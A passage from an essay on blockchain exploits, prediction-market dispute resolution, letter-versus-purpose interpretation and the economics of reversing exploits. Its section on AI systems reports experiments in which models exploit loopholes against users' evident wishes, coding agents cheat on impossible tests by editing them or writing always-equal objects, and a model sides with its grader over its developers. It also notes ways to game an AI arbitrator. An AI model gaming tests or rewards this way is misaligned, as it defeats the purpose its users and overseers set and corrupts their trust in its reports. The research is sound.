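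UMA settles disputes on Polymarket, now one of the largest prediction markets. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the answer stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote in proportion to their holdings, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. UMA has no randomly drawn jury and no appeal to a larger one.

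Most proposed answers never reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, about 1%. Many disputes are also routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, and 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. UMA's good record on routine questions is therefore weak evidence of how it handles contested ones.

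### The minerals deal and Zelensky's suit

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree before April to a minerals deal proposed by US President Donald Trump. People bet about $7 million on it, and it settled as "yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. *Accord* (2026) attributes the result to one participant with about 25% of the voting power in UMA, Polymarket's arbitrator. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them. In effect, it let an exploit of its arbitrator stand because the rules permitted it.

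A quarter of the votes can be enough to decide a dispute because voters have an incentive to match each other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, explains that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once they see large holders backing the wrong answer. The large holders' answer then becomes the Schelling point, the answer voters expect others to choose.

The second dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some news outlets called a suit. Others disagreed because the pieces didn't match and he wore no tie. Traders challenged both "yes" and "no", and token holders settled on "no". Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that by then, trading in the market had reached $242 million and "no" had received 93.25% of the vote.

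Losing traders accused large holders of manipulation. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied it, telling DL News that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the sake of UMA's long-term health. The 93% result is weak evidence for either side, because very few people can produce a lopsided vote. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of UMA's votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%.

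The better defence of the ruling is that voters had a precedent. In May they had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Experienced traders seem to have expected the same answer, because the price of "yes" stayed below 20 cents on the dollar in the final days. But earlier rulings are a poor way to give notice, because the result shocked people who had read only the question and the news and didn't know UMA's past decisions.

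UMA has since introduced a version of its system that lets Polymarket restrict who may propose answers. This should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who decides disputes. UMA's token holders still had that power in October 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Market creators also issue binding clarifications, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 of them. Most came after a question had gone to UMA's system but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications can prevent disputes over wording, but they also mean that people bet under rules that market creators can still add to.

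The problem has grown as more money is at stake. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine holders controlled half the voting power that would decide it. A month later, a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation, according to Vigna (2026) in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

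Designers are trying to weaken the link between wealth and votes. In *Accord*, a tribunal proposed for the Solana blockchain, tokens affect a person's chance of selection, but every juror has an equal vote. This works only if one person can't pose as several jurors. Kleros lets one holder win several votes, partly because large holders could otherwise split their tokens between accounts. A reliable register of real people would solve this problem better, and Kleros has planned courts that use one.

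### Enforcing a ruling outside the blockchain

Kleros had decided more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, while Aragon Court, a similar tribunal, had decided fewer than 50, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). The Kleros cases included escrow payments, insurance claims and disputes over which entries belong on a list. A smart contract can usually carry out the ruling in cases like these, but a tribunal needs a state's help to transfer a house or a bank balance.

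In 2021, a court in Mexico enforced an arbitration award based on a decision by Kleros's jurors. A landlord and a tenant had agreed in their lease that a human arbitrator would put disputes to the jurors. The jurors sided with the landlord, and the arbitrator wrote their decision into an ordinary award. The arbitrator's part was probably essential, because courts generally expect a written award signed by someone they can identify. One case doesn't establish that courts elsewhere would do the same, but it shows that Kleros and the courts can be connected without new legislation.

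The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and judges, offered a more direct connection in its *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021). Parties can adopt the rules with a sentence in a contract or in code. The rules make the outcome of an automatic process legally binding on them, including when the software selects a panel or an AI system to decide. Human arbitrators handle other disputes and aim to decide within 30 days. They can enforce their own ruling by transferring the assets with any private key available to them, or turn to the English courts if they have no key.

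### Language models as arbitrators

Judging whether an event meets a written rule mostly requires reading, so researchers have tested language models on it. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been settled. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, asked each model three times, and took the majority answer.

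| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the study measured agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered "no" on the minerals deal would have been marked wrong. Some models may also have seen later reports of the outcome, since the researchers apparently relied on instructions to prevent this.

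One advantage of a model that owns nothing is that a P + epsilon bribe doesn't work on it. But a party with access to the same model can test hundreds of versions of their evidence and submit the one that wins most often, or plant web pages for the model to find. It is harder to test evidence this way against jurors whom the software hasn't yet drawn.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests that models handle the clearer cases and leave truly ambiguous ones to people. Someone then has to identify the ambiguous cases, which seems hard to do early. When Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in dispute, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

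### Could such a court have handled The DAO or Mango Markets?

Such a tribunal needs assets it can reach and a standard to apply. The DAO came close to meeting the first condition. The attacker's ether was stuck for about six weeks, and jurors in the Alice and Bob example have three days to vote, so there would have been time for a ruling and several appeals. But the attacker's child DAO ran the same code as its parent, so the original code would have had to make the tribunal's rulings enforceable. The tribunal's power would also have had to cover every way money could leave, including the one the programmers had overlooked. That is much easier to ensure in a simple escrow contract than in an investment fund.

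The DAO's terms were a bigger obstacle. They gave the code precedence, so jurors who applied them faithfully might have ruled for the attacker. The founders would have needed a different standard, such as a rule that nobody may withdraw more than the share their tokens represent.

The sum at stake would have been a problem too. *SoK* warns that token votes can fail when an attacker can gain more from a false ruling than it costs to corrupt the vote. The Kleros designers believe this is rare, which is plausible for disputes over websites and insurance claims. But in a $60 million case, an attacker might have found it worthwhile to buy a majority of the court's tokens.

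Eisenberg withdrew the assets from Mango Markets before anyone could have drawn a jury. The platform could have delayed withdrawals that were large relative to its total deposits, while letting ordinary borrowers withdraw at once. Eisenberg took nearly everything, so he would have triggered almost any such limit. But he could have spread the withdrawals over many accounts, so the limit would have had to apply to all withdrawals combined. In a panic, it would then delay honest depositors as well.

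Mango also had no rule against manipulating the price of collateral. If it had adopted one and named a tribunal to apply it, jurors could have compared the times of Eisenberg's purchases and loans and probably reached a verdict within days. They could have returned the depositors' money, but they couldn't have helped people who had bought MNGO on other exchanges, because that money was outside Mango's contracts.

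## Does the code state the whole agreement? Letter and spirit

Jurors, judges and council members who can undo an exploit still have to decide whether the exploiter broke a rule. The program that registered ten times for the shared pot did nothing the code prohibited. If the code is the whole agreement, the other nine owners were just unlucky, but if the agreement also includes what everybody understood the pot to be for, the program's owner broke it. Legal philosophers were arguing about this kind of case decades before smart contracts existed, and their best-known example is a sign banning vehicles from a park.

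### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He argued that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A judge can apply the rule to a car without asking what the law ought to be, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates, and a sensible decision takes account of social aims.

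Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied that even the easy cases depend on purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked about local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles keeps it out. He thought we exclude noisy cars so readily only because they would defeat any purpose the rule might have, such as quiet or safety.

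His second example is closer to an exploit. Police arrest two men under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger waiting for a late train at 3 a.m., sitting upright and gently snoring. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the law applies only to the passenger. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and freed the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he evidently thinks not.

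An exploiter resembles the man with the blanket, because the text allows what he does but the purpose doesn't. His case is harder than the passenger's because fining him punishes him for something the text did not prohibit, while freeing the passenger leaves nobody unexpectedly worse off. Hart noted that judges sometimes read criminal laws by their ordinary meaning because they consider it fairer, even when this defeats other values. Fuller's approach is therefore easier to defend when the exploiter has to return the money than when he faces prison.

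Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the truck and the roller skates raise different problems. The rule's language is unclear about roller skates, but it clearly covers the truck and gives a silly result, so the judge has to decide whether to do anything about it. Schauer argues that we sometimes have to live with a bad result, because otherwise judges, bureaucrats or police officers could rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they can improve on it.

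Most exploits are like the truck, since everyone agrees on what the code did. Someone who wants the code to be final can therefore accept Fuller's argument about purpose, admit that the ten registrations defeated the purpose of the pot, and still hold that nobody should have the power to act on that judgment. That is a claim about whom to trust, and interpreting the code can't settle it.

### Can code be ambiguous?

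Code has a penumbra too, according to James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell. A program runs without a judge having to decide what its words cover, such as whether roller skates are vehicles. But *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) argues that a program means something only in a programming language, and that people decide what the language is. For example, the expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7 of the language Python and 1.5 in version 3.7, because Python's developers changed what the division sign does.

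Blockchains have the same weakness, because their operators can install software that changes what every contract on the chain does. The DAO's terms referred investors to the code on "the Ethereum blockchain", but after the chain split in July 2016, that phrase could refer to either of two chains.

Ambiguity also enters through oracles, which report outside facts to a smart contract. Grimmelmann discusses a lawsuit over a sale of frozen chicken, in which the buyer thought "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling and the seller thought it meant any bird of the species. A smart contract for the sale would have needed somebody to act as the oracle and report whether the seller had delivered chicken, and that person would have had to settle the same argument. The Polymarket dispute over whether Zelensky had worn a suit also turned on the meaning of a word.

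The strongest reply is that running code gives one result for each input. Given a particular chain, software version and ledger state, anyone can work out what a transaction will do. Grimmelmann considers a version of this reply, that 2**3 (two to the third power) is always 8 in Python, and answers that this is true only because Python's users have agreed on what Python is. But he concedes that once the implementation is fixed, a program is far more definite than ordinary language.

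That concession covers most exploits. On 17 June 2016 Ethereum's computers all recorded the same amount of ether moved by the DAO attacker's program. The operators who later took the ether back did so because they disliked the outcome, not because they had found a second meaning in the code. Grimmelmann's argument is good evidence that the finality of code depends on people continuing to agree, but it doesn't show that the attacker misread the code.

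A different weakness of the reply is that it establishes what a program will do, while the parties to an exploit are arguing about what they owe each other. A faulty vending machine may reliably drop two chocolate bars for the price of one, but that doesn't determine whether the customer may keep the second bar. Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, notes that legal scholars disagree about whether a smart contract's code is comparable to a written contract. Max Raskin's *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) favors smart contracts as a form of self-help that courts should not discourage, but still accepts that some unconscionable contracts may need policing.

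### Why no contract covers everything

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do, and what each will receive, in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review the reasons why people almost never write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some facts matter to the parties but no court could verify them. A contract may also look complete when it isn't. For example, "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

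Some gaps remain because one party wants them to. A person who knows about a missing term may keep quiet, since raising it would prompt the other side to fill the gap. The owner in the shared-pot example noticed the missing check and did not mention it.

Gaps are harder to see in a program than in a written contract. A landlord and tenant can both see when a lease doesn't mention pets. But if a programmer never thought about repeat registrations, the program still does something when one arrives, and the result looks like a decision. In the shared pot, nobody decided that one program could have all 100 units. The code has an output for every input, but it is still incomplete as an agreement.

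People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The robot learned its route in an empty room, and when someone puts a vase in the way, it knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it. She expects that her employer could charge her for breaking it or fire her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers would say her contract has an implied term. Both sides relied on such terms when they made the agreement, because they expected a reasonably neutral process to fill the gaps.

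AI researchers call failures like the robot's "specification gaming", which means satisfying the stated objective while defeating its purpose. OpenAI once rewarded a system for earning points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

One standard view in the same body of theory is that authority over cases a contract doesn't cover should go to the party whose decisions add most to the joint value of the project. If published code is final, that authority goes to whoever finds the gap first. This is hard to justify on economic grounds, because the person who drains a fund has usually contributed nothing to it. A better justification for letting the code stand is that every other way of allocating the authority is open to abuse.

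But implied terms are not always obvious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the example by putting medical equipment for trauma patients in the boxes, and nobody cares about the vase. In another version, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and harm their recovery. A worker from the same community would know what to do, but a stranger might not. Blockchain users are mostly strangers to each other, so they have less shared custom to draw on than an employer and a worker in the same town.

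### From the shared pot to arbitrage

Reading rules by letter and by purpose gives different answers in some cases and leaves others open:

| Act | By the letter | Does it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger dozes upright in the station | Forbidden | No |
| A man beds down in the station but is still awake | Allowed | Yes |
| One program registers ten times | Allowed | Yes |
| One owner enters two programs, and each registers once | Allowed | Disputed |
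| A trader profits from a price difference between two exchanges | Allowed | Probably not, although depositors lose money |

The ten registrations are an easy case. Ten programs share 100 units and the code pays out 10 at a time, so the only plausible explanation of those numbers is that each program was meant to be paid once. The purpose is unclear when one person owns two programs. The owner has done nothing wrong if the makers wanted to divide the pot equally among programs, but has taken a double share if they wanted to divide it equally among people. The other owners may sincerely remember an understanding that happens to favour them.

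Schauer explains that by a rule's purpose Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in a reasonable rule, which can differ from what its drafters had in mind. That is the better standard for published code, because participants cannot know what the developers privately intended, and developers whose contract someone has just drained have an incentive to say they never meant to allow it.

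Arbitrage, buying something in one place and selling it at a higher price in another, is harder still. Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, so its price is about $1 per token, and it keeps the product of the two balances constant. Elsewhere, the price rises to $1.21. Ignoring fees, a trader can pay the pool $100, take out about 90.9 tokens and sell them elsewhere for $110, making $10. The people who deposited the pool's assets now own $2,200 worth, instead of the $2,210 worth they would own if they had kept them out of the pool.

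Arbitrage against an exchange's pool of deposits resembles an exploit in that the code permits the trade, the trader gains, and the depositors lose in a way many of them wouldn't have foreseen. But the designers of such exchanges count on arbitrage, because this kind of pool can't look up prices and only trades bring its price back into line with the market. A judge who looked only at the depositors' loss would mistake a normal part of the system for an attack.

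People disagree further about "sandwich" trades, in which bots profit at a customer's expense. Those who think the market exists to give customers a good price will see the bots as exploiters, while those who think it exists for open competition will see them as traders, and may see the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who outwitted the bots, the same way. No published document states which purpose is right, so asking about purpose does not resolve the dispute.

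### How people judge rule-breaking

Philosophers' intuitions about parks and stations may not be typical. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, asked people in 15 countries which acts violated a rule, and their studies included 5,794 people in total. Participants generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others, because the influence of people's moral opinion of an act varied. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople and more willing to set their moral opinions aside.

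The researchers also tested coordination as a possible explanation. Pairs of players who were rewarded for coordinating with each other but could not communicate stuck more closely to the rule's literal meaning. When people disagree about whether an act was wrong, the rule's wording is the most obvious thing to agree on, so it becomes a Schelling point.

The experiment suggests that jurors in tribunals such as Kleros, which pay them for agreeing with each other, will lean towards the letter of a rule, whatever they privately think is fair. But the participants were judging rules in ordinary language, and few jurors can read a smart contract. The text they are most likely to agree on is the description on its website, and a literal reading helps an exploiter only if people are reading the code instead. If the description gives each program's share as 10 units, a literal-minded jury would probably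 rule against the owner who took 100.

The study measured whether people think an act breaks a rule, not whether they think the person should keep the proceeds. A participant could say without contradiction that the man with the blanket broke no rule and that the guard should still send him home.

### Do AI systems recognise the purpose and ignore it?

A person who exploits a loophole usually knows what the rule was for. Researchers have to check whether an AI system also knows, because better instructions are the remedy for a system that misunderstands the rule, but not for one that understands and ignores it. Three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on this question. In each, the system "knows" the purpose only in the sense that it can identify it when asked or that the researchers have told it.

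#### Asking for "some"

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Giving one object complies with a narrow reading of the word, although the user almost certainly wanted more. Llama 3.1 70B gave just one object in 318 of 480 trials, and it generally did so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive.

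The researchers separately asked the models what the user wanted. All but the smallest models, including Llama 3.1 70B, answered correctly every time. So Llama 3.1 70B could identify the user's purpose but acted against it. The experiment's instruction to keep as much as possible gave it a reason to do so, and it behaved rather like an employee applying a stingy company policy.

A second test used a tax law whose conditions, joined by "and" and "or", could be grouped to give the client either a higher or a lower rate. The larger models tended to choose the reading with the lower rate, even when the researchers swapped the rates. But when asked which rate the government would prefer, Llama 3.1 70B chose the higher one only 7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 38%. Some models reasoned that high taxes might harm the economy. These models may have misjudged the government's purpose, so the tax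 results are poor evidence that they ignored it.

When the researchers ran the same test as a card game, the larger models did correctly predict that an opponent would want them to score fewer points. This shows less than it seems to, because an opponent's wishes are not the purpose of a game's rules, and no player has a duty to read the rules in the opponent's favour.

#### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

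Programmers check code with small automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written description of the task. They told AI agents to put the description first, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent could therefore pass the tests only by cheating.

When the researchers changed one expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks taken from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. When they added a second test that contradicted the first, it cheated on 54% of the software tasks.

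Here the instructions stated the purpose, so ignorance is a weak excuse. Some agents edited the tests, which the researchers had forbidden. An agent that deletes one of two contradictory tests might be clumsily trying to repair them. That doesn't explain why agents wrote an object that compares as equal to any value, or code that tracked how often a test had called it so that it could answer differently the second time. GPT-5 did both.

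Clearer instructions reduced cheating much more in some cases than in others. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, while another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time. On the software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with strict wording. Hiding the tests cut cheating there to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. When agents could instead submit a phrase that ended the task and flagged it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This option only slightly reduced performance on the solvable tasks. Much of this cheating seems to have come from pressure to submit something that passed, and a published contract could offer a similar way to report a gap.

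#### Siding with the grader

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. They hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do what the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

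Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used invented documents to separate what a grader rewards from what a developer's leadership prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that its grader rewarded completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

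| Version of o3, without safety training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader in both conditions, even when its developers supposedly wanted the task done at the expense of honesty. The documents also covered the leadership's wishes, so the model had the information it needed to follow them. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. This is the clearest of the three cases in which a model recognised what its developers wanted and did something else.

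The late version already broke promises at about the same rate before reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. OpenAI had not given these intermediate versions safety training, so the percentages do not describe the models that people use. The trend during training is more worrying than any single figure, because it suggests that rewarding a model for its score can make it attend more to the score and less to the people who set the task.

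### Proving that code meets its specification

Many exploits could not have happened if the code had done what its programmers thought it did. Formal verification addresses this by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers. This has often taken a great deal of work. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years.

If such proofs become easy to produce for smart contracts, they should prevent a lot of theft. If the makers of the shared pot tried to prove that it never pays the same program twice, the proof would fail and expose the missing check. Uranium's programmers would have found their error if they had tried to prove that no trade can reduce the product of a pool's balances.

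But a proof compares a program with a specification that somebody has to write. Grimmelmann points out that no formal proof can show that a specification corresponds to anything in the outside world. Suppose Mango's developers had proved that their contracts never lent more than a fixed share of the collateral's market price. Eisenberg could still have made the same trades against the verified contracts, because he changed the market price. A rule that the pot never pays the same program twice also has a loophole, since one owner can enter ten programs.

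Verification would still change the argument over letter and purpose. A specification can be short enough for ordinary participants to read in a plain-language translation, so it gives them better notice than thousands of lines of code. It also records what the makers wanted before anyone stands to gain or lose money from the answer. An exploiter whose move violates the published specification can hardly claim that the move was part of the agreement. The case for letting a move stand is stronger if it satisfies a carefully verified specification than it was for The DAO or Uranium.

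### Giving reasons along with rules

Rule-makers can also explain what their rules are for, so that participants can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes how the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept some firm rules for especially high-stakes matters. This combines Fuller's approach with Hart's, because the model is supposed to reason from purposes in most situations and follow fixed text in a few.

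For participants who want to cooperate, a one-sentence explanation of a mechanism's purpose may be more useful than a page of code, because a reason covers far more cases than a rule. Someone who knows that the pot exists to give each owner an equal share doesn't need separate rules about repeat registrations, second programs and stolen passwords.

Stating a contract's purpose is worth very little when a participant doesn't care about it. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had learned what its developers supposedly wanted and followed the grader anyway, and the agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated even though their instructions told them which text took priority. These experiments show that supplying the purpose isn't enough. Training also has to make the model care about it, and outsiders can't easily check that. Neither experiment tested a model trained on a document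 like Anthropic's constitution, so they do not show that such training fails. But anyone can send an agent trained on anything to a public blockchain, so the makers of a contract cannot rely on the good faith of every participant, even if one company has managed to instil it in its own models.

### What judging by purpose costs

People who judge by purpose will sometimes disagree, so participants can't be sure in advance which moves will be upheld. The best available measure of this uncertainty comes from ordinary law. *Traditional and Computational Canons* looks at disputes in which two recognised principles of interpretation conflicted. Courts chose the more popular reading in four out of five cases, and lawyers with a financial incentive to be accurate predicted that reading about as often. These were contested cases, so the rate for all cases is probably higher. Still, a trader would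 rightly hesitate over a one-in-five risk of losing a lawful profit, whereas code on a given chain returns the same result every time.

The uncertainty is likely to be worse for a blockchain than for a national court. Hannikainen and colleagues found that countries differ in how much people's moral views affect their reading of a rule. A panel from 15 countries may therefore be harder to predict than one from a single country. This gives some support to the old argument that only the code is neutral between cultures.

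Code is predictable only for people who can read it. Most of The DAO's investors would have predicted its behaviour much better from its stated purpose than from its source code. They expected to get back their own share and no one else's. For them, a judge who enforced that expectation would have made the fund more predictable.

Most of the problems come from disputed purposes. A security council could avoid many of them by undoing only results that no informed participant could have thought were intended, and arbitrage would then be safe from reversal. The council would also have to accept some bad results, as Schauer recommends. The owner who entered two programs would keep the 20 units even if the makers had meant to give each person only 10.

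## How the prospect of an override changes behaviour beforehand

An override settles who gets the money from one exploit, but people who expect overrides also behave differently before an exploit happens. Someone hunting for flaws may decide the search isn't worth the trouble. Depositors may decide they can do without an audit, and honest traders may take their business elsewhere. So overriding can be a bad policy even if it gives a fair result in one case.

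### When an exploit pays

A small model with invented numbers makes these effects easier to compare. An exploiter spends *c* looking for a flaw worth *G*. With probability *p*, somebody overrides the outcome, and the exploiter then loses the whole gain and pays a penalty *F*. An exploiter who cares only about average earnings goes ahead when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* > *c*

With a gain of 100, a penalty of 20 and a search cost of 5, an override has to be more than about 79% likely to put the exploiter off. The threshold is (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *F*), and it moves a lot when one of the numbers changes:

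| Gain | Penalty | Search cost | Override probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 79% |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 200 | 5 | 32% |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 98% |

Operators can take back an exploiter's gain, but they can't fine or imprison anyone, so on their own they would have to succeed 95% of the time to deter exploits. Courts can add a penalty large enough to deter them even when an override is unlikely. This is a reason to want both operators and courts involved, although a penalty won't stop thieves whom no court can reach, such as the Lazarus Group.

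In the large recent cases, freezes caught well short of 95% of the money taken. They caught roughly three-quarters in the Cetus case, just under half in Binance's and about a quarter in Kelp's. In the model, losing a given share of the gain has the same average effect as facing that probability of losing all of it. An attacker who expected a freeze like the one in the Cetus case, and no penalty, would spend 5 on the search and keep about 25 of a gain of 100.

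The search cost also includes failed searches. Someone who examines ten contracts, at a cost of 5 each, for every usable flaw spends 50 per success, so a 42% chance of an override is enough to deter them. AI tools that find bugs cheaply raise that threshold again.

### Why depositors might skip an audit

Suppose the depositors in a lending platform have a 10% chance of losing 100, and an audit costing 5 would cut that chance to 2%. If they expect no refund, the audit reduces their expected loss from 10 to 2, a saving of 8, so it is worth buying. If they expect to get half of any loss back, the audit reduces their expected loss only from 5 to 1. That saving of 4 is less than the audit costs, so they skip it. With these numbers, the audit stops being worthwhile once they expect to get back more than 37.5% of any loss.

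Skipping the audit leaves the depositors better off by 1 on average, but it costs whoever pays for the refunds another 4. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss.

Skipping an audit isn't always moral hazard, because overrides can also make audits less useful by deterring exploiters. Suppose overrides cut the chance of a loss from 10% to 5%, and an audit would cut it further to 1%. Even if nobody gets a refund, the audit now lowers the chance of a loss by only 4 percentage points, compared with 9 without overrides. Skipping it can then be sensible, just as it can be sensible to buy fewer locks in a town with few burglars.

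The model also treats the depositors as one person who decides about audits, but in practice a platform's developers usually order the audit. Refunds affect depositors mainly by giving them less reason to look for an audited platform.

### Honest traders have thinner margins

Suppose a trader spends 9 on research and equipment to earn 10 from arbitrage. If operators mistakenly reverse more than 10% of such trades, the trader loses money on average and stops. If they also impose the penalty of 20 with each mistaken reversal, the trader stops once they reverse more than about 3% of trades.

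Honest trading is usually competitive and leaves a small profit, while a successful exploit can bring in many times what it cost. If an override reverses both equally often, it will drive away honest traders at a much lower reversal rate than it takes to deter exploiters. In this example, a 20% reversal rate would end the arbitrage but leave the exploiter with an expected profit of 71. Operators who want more deterrence therefore have to get better at telling exploits from honest trades instead of simply reversing more transactions.

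### Why rescues are hard to refuse

If refunds make losses more likely, a community could announce that it will never pay them. But people may not believe the announcement, because a refund can be the best choice after a loss.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with houses on a flood plain. In their example, it would be best if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. A government that always does what is best at the time will build the dams and levees. People foresee this and build the houses. If they had known the government would never protect the area, they would have stayed away. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan beforehand differs from the best action when the time comes.

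In their two-period version, people make a decision *x*₁ in the first period that depends partly on the policy *π*₂ they expect in the second. The policymaker chooses *π*₂ after people have made that decision, and so ignores the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁. Kydland and Prescott show that the resulting policy is optimal only if that effect is zero or if changes in *x*₁ make no difference to society. For a lending platform, *x*₁ is the decision about the audit, *π*₂ is the decision about a refund, and neither condition holds.

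The audit example shows how much this can cost. Suppose that a loss of 100 causes another 20 of damage if the victims get nothing, because customers leave and related platforms fail. Refunding half of the loss prevents this further damage but costs 5 to arrange. The refund itself only moves money between people, so it doesn't change the total loss.

| Policy | Do depositors buy the audit? | Chance of a loss | Total cost if a loss occurs | Average cost, including the audit |
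|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refund | Yes | 2% | 120 | 7.4 |
| Refund half | No | 10% | 105 | 10.5 |

After a loss, paying the refund is better because the total cost is 105 instead of 120. But a community that everyone expects to pay refunds suffers losses five times as often and ends up worse off on average.

Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker may weigh the whole future correctly at every step and still go wrong, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices shaped earlier expectations. Promising "no bailout next time" doesn't help much. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that the public has seen what policymakers did after earlier floods and may dismiss such promises as empty. A record of refusals is more convincing. After Ethereum declined to rescue the Parity wallets, its users had better reason to expect no help than they had just after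 the 2016 fork.

Kydland and Prescott's second example is about patents. Once something has been invented, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expect this, fewer of them will invent things. Honest traders on a transparent mechanism face a similar problem. After a trader has profited from a price difference, operators could please their depositors by calling the trade an exploit and taking the profit. If they do this often, traders will stop looking for price differences, and the platform's prices will become less accurate. Time inconsistency is therefore an argument against hasty confiscation as well as against generous refunds.

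A rule can sometimes prevent the situation that creates the temptation. A ban on building would keep houses off the flood plain, and a community could promise refunds only for audited platforms. In the example, depositors would then buy the audit, and the average cost would fall to 7.1, lower than under either policy in the table. The community would still face pressure to break its promise when an unaudited platform failed and its users asked for help.

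### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai saw a related problem in socialist economies. State firms knew that the government would cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that the problem can arise even if the lender cares only about money.

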